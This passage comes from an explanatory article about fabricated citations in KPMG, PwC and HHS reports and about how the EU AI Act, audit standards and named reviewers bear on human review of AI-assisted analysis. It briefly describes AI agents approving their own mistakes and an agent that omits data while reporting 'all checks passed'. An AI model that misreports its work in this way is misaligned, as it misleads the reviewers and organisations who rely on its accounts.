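An accurate citation didn't show that the claim was accurate. The citation for KPMG's claim about UBS was one of the five accurate ones, but the article it cited didn't describe AI agents. Six of the 16 citations with apparently invented details, however, led to sources that supported the claims they were cited for. A reviewer who checked only that each source existed would have corrected some harmless errors in titles and left the claim about UBS in place.

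GPTZero inferred AI use from the kinds of error, such as paraphrased titles and topics listed as authors. People rarely make these mistakes so consistently, but the evidence is indirect. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. It also began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, but no result is public.

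It isn't known who approved the references. KPMG's national firms published nearly identical versions of the report, each with its own foreword by a named person, but the people who wrote the forewords didn't necessarily check the footnotes.

The PwC case became public in late July 2026, according to OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). Another installment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covers four reports that PwC Middle East had published since 2024. One of them promoted Citizen Pulse, a system that was supposed to analyze citizens' feedback as it came in. According to the report, the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. None of the pages the report cited mentioned the system. GPTZero found that PwC had run surveys under that name in Australia, but they seemed unconnected to the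 system.

GPTZero judged only four citations in the four reports to be fake. More often, the source was real but didn't contain the claim. One report listed 13 million public charging points for electric cars in China, while the cited source listed 3.58 million. In related data, 13 million is the number of electric cars sold.

The evidence for AI use is a little firmer here. One link in a PwC report contains "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that ChatGPT adds to links, so someone had probably used ChatGPT to find that source, though this doesn't show who wrote the report. GPTZero's detector gave an 84% chance that AI wrote the whole Citizen Pulse report, or 100% without the references, but a reader can't tell whether those figures are calibrated. Critics often fault such detectors for flagging human writing as AI-generated (Fortune, 2026).

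GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding errors, but the Financial Times also verified these, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. PwC told the newspaper it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", The Decoder reported. New citations can support the claims about the four governments only if those governments actually use Citizen Pulse.

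Errors like these can spread to other reports. GPTZero got ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to repeat false claims from one of the PwC reports. An analysis agent that repeated those claims and cited PwC would pass a citation check.

### A grant policy in court

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. It published two notices, one of them the Office of Population Affairs' *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026). Applicants had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which the notices defined as understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later, HHS canceled nearly all existing grants. Two counties and two nonprofit organizations sued.

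According to a declaration filed with their motion, five of the seven articles cited in the notices could not be found as cited. Two seemed completely made up. The other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals.

In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that some studies appeared not to exist or not to support what HHS had cited them for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He didn't find that HHS had used AI, and didn't need to, because US administrative law requires an agency to act reasonably and explain its reasons, whoever or whatever drafted them. The opinion doesn't identify who approved the citations. HealthDay (2026) reported that HHS didn't answer The Washington Post's request for comment.

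On August 19, Cooper blocked the new policy while the case continues, but he didn't restore the canceled grants. The missing studies take up only a few lines of his opinion, though HealthDay's account makes them sound like the main reason for the ruling. Cooper also found that HHS had used vague terms, offered no evidence for requiring abstinence teaching everywhere, and failed to acknowledge how much it was changing the program, so he would probably have blocked the policy even if every citation had been correct. The parties were still disputing the grant money in mid-September, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

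HHS had already been warned about its citations in May 2025, when reporters found that its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. The White House attributed the problem to formatting.

### Errors that outsiders can't find

All these reports were public, and anyone can look up a citation. The groups suing HHS stood to lose money, and they found the false citations within about three weeks. KPMG's report was online for almost eight months before GPTZero published its findings.

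GPTZero found the KPMG and PwC reports with an automated search for suspicious citations. Such a search can't find a report that cites every source correctly but draws a wrong conclusion from real data. The known cases show that published reports can contain invented sources, but not how many do, or whether invented sources are the most common kind of error or just the easiest to find.

Calculation errors can go unnoticed for years, even in work done without AI. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper linking high government debt to slow growth. A spreadsheet formula had left five of 20 countries out of an average, an error nobody could have found by reading the paper or looking up its references. It became public only in 2013, after the economists had given their spreadsheet to a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, who couldn't reproduce their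 results. He and two colleagues also disputed some of the economists' other choices.

Analyses that companies don't publish get even less outside scrutiny. If the furniture shop's agent leaves a month of orders out of its analysis and the shop cancels its courier's contract as a result, no outsider will see the calculation.

Even public review by experts can miss errors that are easy to catch. Fortune reported in January 2026 that GPTZero had found invented citations in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper had passed three or more reviewers. This probably means that reviewers don't look up references, though they could if asked. It doesn't show how well they judge an analysis.

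### What EU law requires of a reviewer

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act give human review legal weight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
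- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore divides responsibility among the reviewer, the organization and the developer. A developer who provides only a finished answer, with no way to interpret it, makes proper oversight impossible and would have difficulty meeting Article 14.

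The requirement on automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when the AI's advice was flawed.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Even then, it won't cover most business reports, because the Act doesn't class ordinary analysis as high-risk. It wouldn't have covered any of the reports by Deloitte, KPMG or PwC.

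Article 50(4) has applied since August 2, 2026. Anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The OECD's summary of the PwC case, for example, carries the label "AI generated". Disclosure is not required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it.

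The exemption makes sense for a newspaper whose editor rewrites and checks an AI draft. But the article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and a company can hold editorial responsibility without naming anyone. Suppose KPMG published its report in Belgium today and AI had written parts of it. If someone at the firm had read it for style, KPMG could argue that it needed no label, even if nobody had opened the sources. So readers can't assume that someone checked the facts in a report just because it has no label.

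Records of the review would make the exemption harder to abuse. In December 2025, the European Commission published a draft code of practice under which publishers relying on the exemption would document who was responsible, how they organized the review, and when they approved the final version. These records would help a regulator ask what the reviewer had done, but the code wouldn't set a minimum number of facts to check.

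### Standards that say who signs

Some professions already have stricter rules. Auditors of companies listed in the United States must follow AS 1215, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's documentation standard. Their records must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The records must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when.

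Deloitte, KPMG and PwC all carry out such audits, so they know how to keep these records. The standard doesn't apply to their consulting reports because those aren't audits. If it had applied to KPMG's report, the file would have had to name whoever reviewed the claim about UBS and contain the evidence for it. An investigator could then have learned in minutes whether anyone had opened the article.

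The Aqua Book, the British government's guide to producing its own analysis, separates four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver decides whether the checking was good enough. The assurer should be independent of the analyst, and the amount of checking should match what is at stake. The team records its data, its assumptions and the checks it made. With a record of assumptions, the reviewer of the courier analysis could see what the finished text leaves out, such as whether the agent counted canceled orders.

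An AI agent that does the analysis shouldn't also be its assurer, since agents often approve their own mistakes. The employee who wrote the request shouldn't be the only assurer either, because that person may be hoping for a particular answer.

Signed records don't guarantee good work. In 2024, the US audit regulator's inspectors found that auditors had signed opinions without enough evidence in about 39% of the audits inspected. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But the records did let the inspectors find the failures.

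### Does a named reviewer create accountability?

Supporters of named reviewers argue that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result, and that a signature shows others whom to ask. Lawyers already work this way. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT to find precedents, several of which didn't exist, and another signed the filings without checking them. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000, because lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, whatever tool they use.

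The fine settled who was responsible, but courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings, all from people who knew they would be held responsible. Holding filers responsible may have prevented others, but nobody can measure whether it did.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued against this approach in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where investigators first blamed the operators. A light on their control panel had indicated that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. A reviewer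 who sees only "all checks passed" in an agent's report is in much the same position.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. He would put the burden on the agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the decision, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and give the public a chance to reject the plan.

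Elish's objection doesn't fit most of the errors in the published reports, because a reviewer could have caught them. At five minutes each, checking KPMG's 45 citations would have taken less than four hours, and checking the seven in the HHS notices about half an hour. A reviewer who opened the page on the Danish government's website would have seen that it didn't support PwC's claim. If a named reviewer had signed off on these references, it would have been fair to hold that person responsible.

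The cases don't show that naming a reviewer would have prevented the errors. The people who signed KPMG's forewords evidently didn't catch them. Accountability didn't depend on a publicly named reviewer either, since Deloitte returned money, KPMG withdrew its report, and a court blocked HHS's policy without one. The clients, the companies KPMG had described and the grant recipients could all hold an organization to account. A reader with no contract and no grounds to sue has much less power, and PwC reportedly only corrected its citations.

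Elish's objection is much stronger for errors that don't show in the text. If the agent drops a month of orders from the courier report, and the manager of the furniture shop signs it without access to the order data, blaming the manager would be unfair. It would also leave the fault in place, because the next report would go to another reviewer without the data. The same is true of blaming a reviewer who gets an afternoon to check 200 claims. Whoever set that deadline is responsible for the claims that nobody had time to check.

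A signature is therefore fairer, and more useful to readers, if it covers specific checks. The manager might write, "I compared the number of orders per month with our records and read the courier's current terms. I did not rerun the analysis." The manager should then answer for an error in the order count, while the shop should answer for an error in the analysis, because it acted on the conclusion knowing that nobody had rerun the work.

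A firm that promises human review can also meet Green's demand for evidence on a small scale. It can plant ten false claims in draft reports, some with invented sources and some with missing data, count how many its reviewers catch, and then remove the rest. If the reviewers catch most of the invented sources but few of the data errors, their signature is better evidence that a report's sources exist than that its data are right. The firm could then give reviewers the data and test them again.
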